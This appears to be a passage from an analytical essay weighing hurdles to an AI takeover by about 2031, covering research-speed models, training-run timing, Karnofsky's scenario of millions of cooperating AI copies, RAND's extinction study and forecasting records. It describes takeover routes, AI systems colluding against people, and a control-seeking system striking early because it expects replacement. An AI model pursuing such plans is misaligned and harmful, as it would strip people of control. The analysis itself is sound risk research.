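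The estimate relies on how companies respond to prices. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Compute and labour are substitutes if the value is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and the laboratories bought so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity is 2.58. On that estimate, labour can substitute for compute, so a shortage of compute would not cap the speed of research.

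Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

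Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted, which alone could push the estimate towards zero. The first estimate depends heavily on how they calculated the price of compute. Another method lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements.

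Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive and suggest how AI companies could get better evidence. A company could randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to its research teams and compare their progress. A less expensive experiment would vary the number of AI agents instead of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

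The survey would probably not settle the dispute, though, because the competing values of *s* give almost the same answer for small changes. With equal weights, doubling labour speeds up research by 41% if *s* is 0 and by 40% if it is −0.2, and no manager can guess that precisely. With a hundred times as much labour, research becomes 10 times as fast if *s* is 0 and 6 times as fast if it is −0.2. An experiment might detect that difference. AI agents make such an experiment possible for the first time, since no company could give a team a hundred times as many people.

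### Growth spurts

A bottleneck inside the training process can also limit what labour achieves, which is why Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts. Suppose AI halves the cost of one of two equally expensive training steps every month, and nobody improves the other. Overall efficiency rises by 33% in the first month, 20% in the second, 11% in the third and less than 2% in the sixth.

Someone who extrapolated from the first month alone would predict a 30-fold improvement within a year. The actual improvement would be slightly less than twofold, about as much as human researchers now achieve in eight months. An early acceleration is therefore weak evidence of a lasting one unless it covers most of the process.

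The two steps follow the same formula as labour and compute, with *s* = −1, because the total resources needed are the sum of what each step needs. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking an improvement takes little time or compute, as when engineers make a finished model run faster. They expect smaller gains from designing new kinds of model, where a proper test may require a long training run. Several spurts of progress in a row could look much like continuous acceleration.

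### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, thinks a large part of AI research is hard to automate. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, published in April 2025, he describes messy work in which researchers look through data, build up intuitions and sometimes commit to a big training run on a hunch. He sees AI systems as better suited to rapid trial and error on a narrow target, such as lowering a model's loss. Lambert recalls that his team added a small set of artificial examples to teach a model to follow instructions, and the model unexpectedly improved at mathematics and reasoning, which a search focused on a narrow target would miss.

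Lambert was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automation makes AI research many times faster within a few years. He also doubted that companies short of compute would give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI researchers.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thinks a rapid explosion driven by software is likely, replied under the essay. He pointed out that in *AI 2027*, the largest speed-ups come only once AI is better than people at the whole research job, including the messy parts that Lambert described. AI that can do all the programming makes research only about five times as fast in the scenario, and Greenblatt himself expected about three times.

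Their disagreement is therefore largely about how long the step from programmer to researcher would take. Greenblatt guessed that people working without AI help would need 3 to 10 years, not 30. He noted that the field went from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to GPT-4 in about ten years. He thought that was a much larger step, though he admitted that growing compute had contributed a lot. Developers could also train models to predict the results of experiments, or reward them for ideas that improve performance. With his threefold speedup, the step would take about 1 to 3.3 years.

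Greenblatt argued that successful AI researchers would save a company more compute than they used by speeding up the decline in the cost of running a model of a given ability. That cost was already falling 9- to 40-fold a year. He conceded that companies' decision to use much of their compute to serve customers was some evidence that research brings lower returns than he believed.

In March 2026 Lambert restated his view in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that AI has become central to building AI, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than explosive. One source of friction is that similar models tend to produce similar ideas. Another is the difficulty of supervising many agents. A researcher who gains a lot from directing 3 or 4 agents may gain little more from 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects the final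 bottlenecks to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take.

Events since then have weakened some of this case. OpenAI has given its coding agents a far larger share of its research compute. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast also fits poorly with linear progress. However, a doubling is far below the speeds in *AI 2027*, and friction could still be causing heavy losses. Lambert's supervision problem also depends on people assigning the tasks. He thinks AI managers would soon meet the same limit, but nobody has yet shown where that limit is for them.

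### The time each round takes

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for a new model to finish training before that model can help build the next one. Ord shows that this wait, the generation time, changes how an intelligence explosion can unfold. Many earlier models of such an explosion treated improvement as continuous, as if each better algorithm instantly made every AI researcher better. Under that assumption, capability can go to infinity at a definite date.

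Ord's model instead divides progress into rounds. Capability reaches infinity in finite time only if two conditions hold:

- The durations of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to an infinite total.

The first condition is much harder to meet, because rounds must shorten fast enough for their total time to stay finite. Rounds lasting 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to two years, so infinitely many fit into that time. Rounds lasting 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also get shorter, but their total has no limit. If no round can take less than a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and capability stays finite however large the finite gain from each round is.

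In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. In his example, the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and each later one takes 3 months. After five years the computers are 512 times as fast. If the AI systems had never sped up, the computers would be less than 6 times as fast.

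With this limit, growth first speeds up and then settles into a steady exponential, doubling every three months. Ord finds this kind of path plausible for AI, followed by a plateau as the systems approach some upper limit. Growth can also keep accelerating with rounds of fixed length if each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Suppose each round adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth round. It never becomes infinite, but it grows faster than any exponential.

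Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring the generation time close to zero. An agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that soon stops helping if the underlying model stays the same. Improvements to pretraining take months to show results, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. This hurdle is about as certain as any in the debate, and it rules out the most extreme outcome.

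A takeover doesn't require infinite capability, so the danger remains even though slow training runs prevent infinite growth. Ord gives the example of a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration, in which each year would bring a decade of human-led progress. If a new generation still took four months, each model would be more than three years of ordinary progress ahead of its predecessor. About three years separated GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, from ChatGPT. Slow training runs would then give people fewer but larger jumps to prepare for, which could make each one harder to handle safely.

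Measurements during the process may not show how far it will go. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but it need not be heading for infinity. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, since these determine which kinds of growth are possible.

### How much progress could fit into one year

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate the chances of finite but fast outcomes. Their simulation starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and it holds compute fixed while software improves. They give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years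 of progress would. For the same amounts of progress within four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%.

A year of progress here means a tenfold increase in effective compute, the recent yearly rate, so three years of progress would be a thousandfold increase, achieved through software alone.

The simulation draws its main inputs from wide ranges. When the AI researchers arrive, software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The return to research, adjusted for fixed compute, starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and falls as software approaches its limits. Those limits are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, a range based partly on guesswork.

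They also assume that *s* is 0, meaning there is no hard cap on speed, which sceptics dispute. The assumption matters less at the start. A 900-fold increase in labour would speed up research about 10-fold if *s* were −0.2 and about 5-fold if it were −0.4, and both figures fall within their range. But a cap would prevent much of the acceleration that follows, so someone who thinks *s* is −0.4 should put the chances well below 60% and 20%. In the earlier note on bottlenecks, Davidson allowed for a possible cap and gave a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year, equivalent to five years of progress.

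Other simplifications in the model could make its estimate too low or too high. Compute would probably keep growing, which would add to the total, but weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements before full automation, leaving fewer for the explosion. Davidson and Houlden also simulated a version in which developers must retrain each generation from scratch and use part of their software gains to shorten the training runs, and the main conclusions did not change. They still describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures.

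All these probabilities also assume that AI has already taken over AI research and that nobody pauses to check its work. A forecaster who sees a 50% chance of reaching that point by the end of 2030 would give about a 30% chance of three years' progress in a single year before the end of 2031, and about a 10% chance of ten years' progress.

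## Whether takeover needs the abilities that the hurdles hold back

A year of very fast AI progress would bring a takeover closer only if it produced the abilities that takeover requires, and people disagree about what those are. A hurdle that stops progress near human level would prevent takeover if an AI system has to surpass people at nearly everything, but not if a large number of roughly human-level systems would be enough.

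### How capable the systems would have to be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers", far better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking, making money and developing technology. Takeover stories of this kind usually involve an intelligence explosion, so anything that prevents the explosion counts strongly against them.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, thinks much less could suffice. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines an AI system that can do everything a remote worker can do, and no more. He estimates that the compute used to train such a system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run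 more copies on it. If they cooperated against humanity, people would face something like a rival civilisation, even if none of its members was smarter than a person. Karnofsky discussed the same idea in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. He assumes hostile aims and cooperation so that he can focus on whether an attempt could succeed.

The argument still depends on compute. Karnofsky assumed that the system would arrive around 2036, and an earlier date makes his numbers smaller. If a human-level copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is one estimate for the brain, a year of work takes about 3 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations feasible by 2030, and that much compute could run about 6 million copies for a year. That is about three times the size of the US armed forces, but little more than 0.1%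 of the world's working-age population. The estimate is very rough. If each copy needed a tenth of the compute, the number would be 60 million.

If Karnofsky is right, diminishing returns to research and slow training runs matter much less than missing abilities. They mainly limit how far and how fast AI can go beyond human level, which his scenario doesn't require. Missing abilities still matter because each copy of the AI has to do a skilled person's job. A sceptic can therefore reject the scenario for the near term if they think AI will not learn on the job by 2031, but not just because they doubt the intelligence explosion.

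Another objection is that an AI system's power is relative to everyone else's, including that of other AI systems. If many companies and governments have equally capable AI, one hostile system faces all the rest. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power fails if the AI systems side with one another against people. The disagreement is then about whether AI systems would cooperate. Systems with different aims would be rivals, and might threaten each other as much as humans threaten them. Copies of a single model are more likely to share an aim, so the balance is weakest where one model is used for much of the work.

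People also start with nearly all the resources. Those who expect takeover sometimes point out that *Homo sapiens* outlasted every other human species. Sceptics answer that Neanderthals did not control the planet, foresee the danger or have the power to wipe out their rivals easily. The more intelligent side probably wins a long contest, but the side with far more resources usually wins a short one. Five years is short, and the AI systems that would take part do not exist yet.

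### Narrow and broad capability

Rapid progress might also fail to produce a system that can do every remote job. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from broad capability, which makes it useful in the rest of the economy. AI can speed up its own development through narrow capability alone. Better algorithms also improve broad capability, but the gains may shrink as the algorithms improve.

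Suppose that each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the yearly gain in efficiency by 1.2%. The gain then grows faster than efficiency, so progress in algorithms accelerates. Suppose also that each 1% rise in efficiency weakens the effect of better algorithms on broad capability by 0.3%. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, broad capability accelerates only if the first number minus the second is above 1, and here it is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Once efficiency has risen tenfold, algorithms are improving 58% faster than at the start, but broad capability is growing 21% more slowly.

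Cunningham and colleagues find this pattern plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while a lack of data could hold AI back in other practical work.

Takeover would draw on some abilities that an AI system can test quickly and others that it can't. A system can check whether it has found a flaw in a piece of software, so its skill at finding flaws could improve quickly. It gets much slower and less certain feedback on whether it can keep people's trust, run an organisation or carry out a plan over many months. If progress speeds up only in the skills that are easy to test, it might produce systems with extraordinary technical skill and poor practical judgement. Such systems could do great damage, but it is doubtful that they could hold on to power.

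Some sceptics expect this unevenness to last. They argue that training removes the flaws that hurt a system in its usual work and leaves others in place, just as Bobby Fischer could believe in conspiracy theories without it hurting his chess. Nobody trains AI to take over the world, so they expect its flaws at that task to remain. But companies want AI that can plan, negotiate, manage staff, do research and secure computers, and takeover would use most of the same skills. General-purpose models also tend to improve at many things together, as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

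That tendency has limits. For example, two models that roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index scored clearly differently on its office tasks. Sceptics sometimes go further and predict that teams of specialised programs, each with only a modest manager, will always beat general ones. Even if that is right, a capable general system could build or use specialised programs itself, as people use chess engines.

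### Experiments, factories and robots

An AI system with the necessary intelligence would still have to act in the physical world. Critics complain that many takeover scenarios leave out how long this takes.

Research needs data and experiments as well as thinking. Academics publish over 100 times as many articles a year as they did about seventy years ago, but science and the economy have not obviously sped up to match. In many fields, progress depends on collecting the right data. A few frames of video showing a falling apple contain no sign that masses attract each other, so even a perfect reasoner could not deduce the law of gravity from them. Calculation cannot always replace experiments. The memory needed to solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly grows exponentially with the number of particles, so scientists use approximations and test the results in the laboratory.

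People often cite the program AlphaZero to show how fast AI can learn, because it surpassed human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. But people had spent much longer developing the program, and Go has fixed rules, a fully visible board and a clear winner. Scientists do not know all of nature's rules in advance, so an AI system can't practise most sciences by playing against itself.

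Some evidence supports the optimists too. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, gave biologists answers that used to require slow laboratory work. In many industries, costs fall fairly predictably as people put in more effort. And if new ideas depend on an accumulation of earlier ones, many fast-thinking AI systems could accumulate them sooner. These points make a large acceleration plausible in some fields, but they don't remove the need for experiments in others.

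A takeover plan that needs a lot of physical trial and error takes longer, can fail through bad luck and gives people more chances to notice it.

Manufacturing is even slower. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from its first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Even if AI had cut the fighter's schedule by two-thirds, the work would have taken five years, which is the whole near-term window. Budgets and approvals also delay human projects, so these examples may overstate the minimum time physically needed.

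However, an AI system might not have to build everything itself. Karnofsky expects people to use AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and possibly to give it direct control of many robots and weapons. In that case, human companies and governments would do most of the manufacturing. This argument is stronger for later decades than for the next five years, because adopting AI so widely and building the robots would also take time.

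Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, disputes that robots are a separate hurdle. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without a research project, and that a truly general AI system could do the same. He adds that such robots are already capable and fairly cheap. If he is right, software would no longer hold robots back, but factories would still have to produce them in large numbers.

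### Control is easier than extinction

In 2025 the research organisation RAND studied what AI would need to drive humanity extinct. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. It then examined whether an AI system could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try.

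The team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to cause but that it could not rule it out. An AI system would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people once society had begun to collapse

Without all four, the team found, the attempt would fail.

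*Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it eliminated virtually everyone, across all the environments people inhabit, and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Takeover doesn't require that. An AI system could control humanity without aiming to kill anyone, and it could have people keep the power stations running. At least two of RAND's four requirements therefore don't apply to takeover.

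The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on existential risks, makes this objection in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, only about 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. The Observatory adds that an AI system in control could cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace.

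The example supports the distinction between control and extinction, but it makes control look too easy. Germany had already invaded the Netherlands with a large army, which could then occupy the country. An AI system would need some equivalent of that army to enforce its demands, so it would still face the hurdles of manufacturing and robots.

A reader of the Observatory's piece defended RAND by saying that it had deliberately limited its question to extinction. That defence is fair, but it also means that sceptics can't use the study to show that takeover is implausible. Ambiguous terms in the debate make this mistake easier. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who give a probability of "doom" mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

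AI systems that need human help to take over would still have to persuade people, and critics doubt that they could win over large groups. Napoleon and other conquerors owed much of their following to personal presence and past success, which a system that communicates through a screen would lack. A system that worked through a human leader would depend on that leader, and governments could freeze the accounts of one that relied on money. Persuading whole populations is also hard to practise, because reinforcement learning works best with quick, clear feedback.

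The Observatory replies with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's remark that people may wage entire wars because they believe in an illusion. Ideas can spread without a charismatic leader present, and some people will do a job simply because they are paid. Neither side has much direct evidence about persuasion on this scale, so persuasion is a weak basis for great confidence that takeover is either easy or impossible.

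### Whether failed attempts would protect people

One way to think about the danger is to ask whether each AI system seeks control and whether it could get it.

| | Does not seek control | Seeks control |
|---|---|---|
| Could not take control | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| Could take control | Powerful helper | Takeover |

Sceptics who use this scheme expect early systems to stay in the top row, because taking over the world is very hard and every complex program has flaws. They also expect some warning shots. A system that seeks control may know that developers will soon replace it with a stronger one that has different aims, which gives it a reason to act early even if it will probably fail. People would respond to the failure with closer monitoring, better security and more safety research. If those defences improve faster than AI does, no later system reaches the bottom right corner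 of the table.

The hope that a failed takeover attempt will warn people depends on a system that is capable enough to want control and try for it, but not capable enough to see that it should wait. That range of capability may be narrow. People may also respond badly to the warning, as many governments did to Covid-19. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. After each failed attempt, somebody may build a more capable system.

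Some people who worry about AI accept much of the sceptics' case. They agree that takeover is not certain, that it will probably not happen overnight and that there may be warnings, but they still expect humans to lose control eventually unless safety methods improve. These concessions help the sceptics a lot on a claim about 2031, since a sceptic only has to show that the remaining steps take several years. They don't settle whether those years would make people any safer in the longer term.

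### Slower progress and later progress

A delay lowers the total risk if people use the time well, or if slower progress is safer in itself. Otherwise it moves the same risk to a later date.

Fast progress is dangerous in itself, as Ord argues, because safety research falls behind, the jumps between models grow and the leading developer pulls further ahead. For example, when effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company three months ahead of its rival has about 1.8 times as much. If progress became ten times as fast, the same three-month lead would give it more than 300 times as much.

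Most of these reasons support slowing AI progress more than delaying it. Suppose AI stopped improving for two years and then resumed at its old pace. Safety researchers would gain two years, but the later jumps and leads would be as large as before. If AI improved at half the speed instead, the jumps and leads would shrink as well. Most of the restrictions Ord mentions would also shrink the jumps and leads, or would let people check each stage. They include limits on how much capability may rise in a month, enforced pauses at certain levels and a requirement to keep meaningful human control.

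Technical hurdles can slow progress without any such rule. A shortage of chips is probably the most helpful hurdle, because it restrains every developer for as long as it lasts and usually eases gradually. It also limits how many copies of a dangerous system anyone could run. But if the hurdle is a missing idea, a single discovery could remove it.

### A late breakthrough and a surplus of chips

Byrnes expects such a discovery. He agrees with many sceptics that large language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers improve them. He thinks, for example, that they will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human intervention. But human brains can do this, so he concludes that a better learning method exists and that somebody will find it.

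Byrnes expects this method to train a human-level system with less than a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would need less than about 2 × 10²². Epoch AI judged that a training run ten million times that size would be feasible by 2030.

Forecasters call this kind of surplus a compute overhang. If developers keep building data centres while the crucial idea is missing, they will already have enough chips to exploit it as soon as someone finds it. If the stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, delaying the breakthrough by five years would mean almost 400 times as many chips were available when it came. The sceptical argument from a missing idea is therefore stronger if chips are scarce too.

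In Byrnes's scenario, the new kind of AI goes from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, with no more than about 30 person-years of research. Training from scratch to adult human level takes perhaps a couple of weeks. The AI doesn't need to improve itself for this to happen, so the hurdles to an intelligence explosion would not prevent it. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system, which would make it very hard for governments to control. Byrnes doubts that even a careful developer could lengthen the process by more than some months.

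He still wants the breakthrough to come later, because safety research is making progress but is nowhere near ready. He thinks researchers have to do this work before the new method looks important, since there will be little time afterwards. He also fears that campaigns against language models could help people looking for a replacement, who can present their work as the safer alternative.

A comment under Byrnes's essay argues that superintelligence would arrive more gradually. Somebody will probably have a weaker version of the method before anyone has the complete one. Developers could combine that version with language models, or run it in a huge data centre to make up for its inefficiency. The commenter expects a large system that automates much of AI research to appear more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip. On this view, a surplus of chips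 brings the first useful version forward, and people get some warning.

Language models also have a fairly simple core, which the commenter thinks would fit into a 30-page guide, but getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research. Byrnes asks what would slow progress on the new method once it worked at all. The commenter answers that early versions might be inefficient, needing 1,000 times as much compute as the brain to match top experts. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, closing that gap would take a little over six years. At tenfold a year, it would take three. Byrnes and the commenter disagree partly about whether the method will come from one insight or many, which nobody can settle until the method exists.

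How closely the method resembles current AI also matters. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that it will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. If so, it should run well on existing chips, which makes an overhang more likely. But it should also be easier to combine with language models, which makes a gradual arrival more likely.

Byrnes predicted that language models would remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine. That now looks doubtful, because AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes had pointed out that nobody had proved it despite a million-dollar prize, and it is still a good example of how long a valuable idea can take to find. But if language models can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, they might also help find a new kind of AI, and a missing idea would then hold progress back for less time.

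In mid-2025, Byrnes thought the new method would probably take 5 to 25 years. He doubted it would arrive sooner, though he ruled nothing out. If the probability is spread evenly over that range, the method has about a 7.5% chance of arriving before the end of 2031. This is a rough estimate based on a guess, and takeover would be somewhat less likely than the breakthrough. But Byrnes thinks today's methods are a dead end, and even his dates give a figure well above the 1% or 2% that many people would call negligible.

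## How well past judgements about hurdles have held up

Byrnes's dates are one person's judgement, like most estimates of how long a hurdle will last. People have made such judgements about AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have now passed. If one side has regularly misjudged hurdles, that is a reason to correct its present estimates, at least for similar hurdles.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

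The most recent scoring of forecasts favours people who thought the hurdles were small. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

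Todd scored his own forecasts too. He was more bullish than most members of LEAP, a forecasting panel that he joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
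| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but AI got close to that level more than three years early. He attributes his errors partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, which often led him to choose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If scores grow by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

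The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent thought AI would not solve an open problem of Millennium Prize standard until about 2054. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

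These misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they share a cause. A forecaster who wrongly expected the trend to slow would underestimate progress on every benchmark. Most of the questions also concern tasks with clear scores. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right.

Another group, made up largely of people who feared rapid AI progress, predicted benchmarks better and did not, on the whole, exaggerate that progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the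 result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were slightly too high on one programming benchmark and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity one. They expected the leading companies' revenue to reach $16 billion a year, about half the true figure.

But respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected such machines sooner. Someone can expect high scores and still think they are little evidence of an ability to do real work, which is roughly Ege Erdil's position. So accurate benchmark predictions don't show who is right about the remaining hurdles.

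The respondents misjudged one hurdle that is more directly related to harm. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025. Many doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI's models met the standard for the higher rating that year.

### Hurdles that lasted longer than enthusiasts said

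Self-driving cars are the usual example of technical hurdles lasting longer than predicted. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a desert race of about 130 miles organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016, Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, and five years later it still served only a few American cities.

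Fifteen years passed between the desert race and the taxi service largely because streets produce many rare situations, and a car has to handle nearly all of them safely. Takeover would also involve long stretches of unscripted action in the physical world, so the example is stronger evidence for the sceptics than any mathematics score is against them. The comparison is imperfect because a hostile AI system, unlike a taxi company, would not need a licence or an excellent safety record before it could expand, and it could tolerate accidents that would shut such a company down.

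Forecasts of general AI have an even longer record of missed dates. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists many of them. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. Simon said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Hans Moravec, who based his forecast on the growth of computing power, expected humanlike computers by about 2010.

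Specialists have also overestimated technical hurdles. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that computers might need another ten years to beat the best players. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years later.

### What a fair sample would contain

People have both overestimated and underestimated technical hurdles, so selected examples can make either side look foolish. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful atomic power in September 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion power within two decades, but no fusion plant supplies electricity yet.

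Collections of forecasts have the same problem if their editors choose entries by outcome or by fame. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions accepts only failed and still-open predictions, so every settled entry is a failure. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes one success among five settled forecasts. But its entries are the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. It also counts a forecast as a miss whether the event comes one year late or thirty years late.

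Todd's period is a selective sample too, since almost any forecaster will look too cautious over 18 months in which progress was unusually fast. Sceptics also no longer cite the easier hurdles, because AI has already overcome them. The remaining hurdles may therefore take longer to overcome than the pace of past progress suggests.

None of the records above comes close to being a fair reference class. A fair one would start with every hurdle that informed people had named by some date, such as the end of 2020, before anyone knew which would last. It would include how long they expected each hurdle to last and with what probability. Five years later, somebody would check which hurdles had stopped progress, which had only slowed it, and which ones developers had avoided. Hurdles with a common cause would count as one case.

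The widest possible reference class is all technology forecasts. In *Import AI 463*, Clark (2026) reports the law professor Matthew Tokson's view that people have a very poor record of making them. That is a reason to widen one's range of dates in both directions, and it counts equally against a developer's confident schedule and a sceptic's 98% certainty that a hurdle will hold until 2032.

### How the *AI 2027* dates have moved

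The best-documented forecast revisions are by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Most of these dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Each is the year by which the forecaster saw a 50% chance of AGI, which here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| When the forecast was made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
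|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers reported the later dates given in January 2026 as a retreat from a prediction that AI would arrive in 2027. This was partly a misunderstanding. The scenario described what its authors thought most likely, and the most likely year for AI to arrive can be well before the year by which it has even odds of having arrived, if there is a long tail of later dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland adds that many details were individually improbable, and recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the scenario's AI systems adopt.

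But the forecast dates really had slipped, by two to four years in nine months. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI along the way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then brought their dates forward by about a year and a half because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

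In August, Lifland gave a 50% chance that coding would be fully automated by January 2030. In November, the group forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, would arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would exist before 2028. The main reason for this large shift was METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

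A sceptic can fairly object that forecasts this unstable deserve little trust. But the same surprise would have thrown a sceptic's forecast off by more, and the forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, which at least suggests that they respond to evidence. Forecasts made since August are also not quite comparable with earlier ones, because they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by the same three authors.

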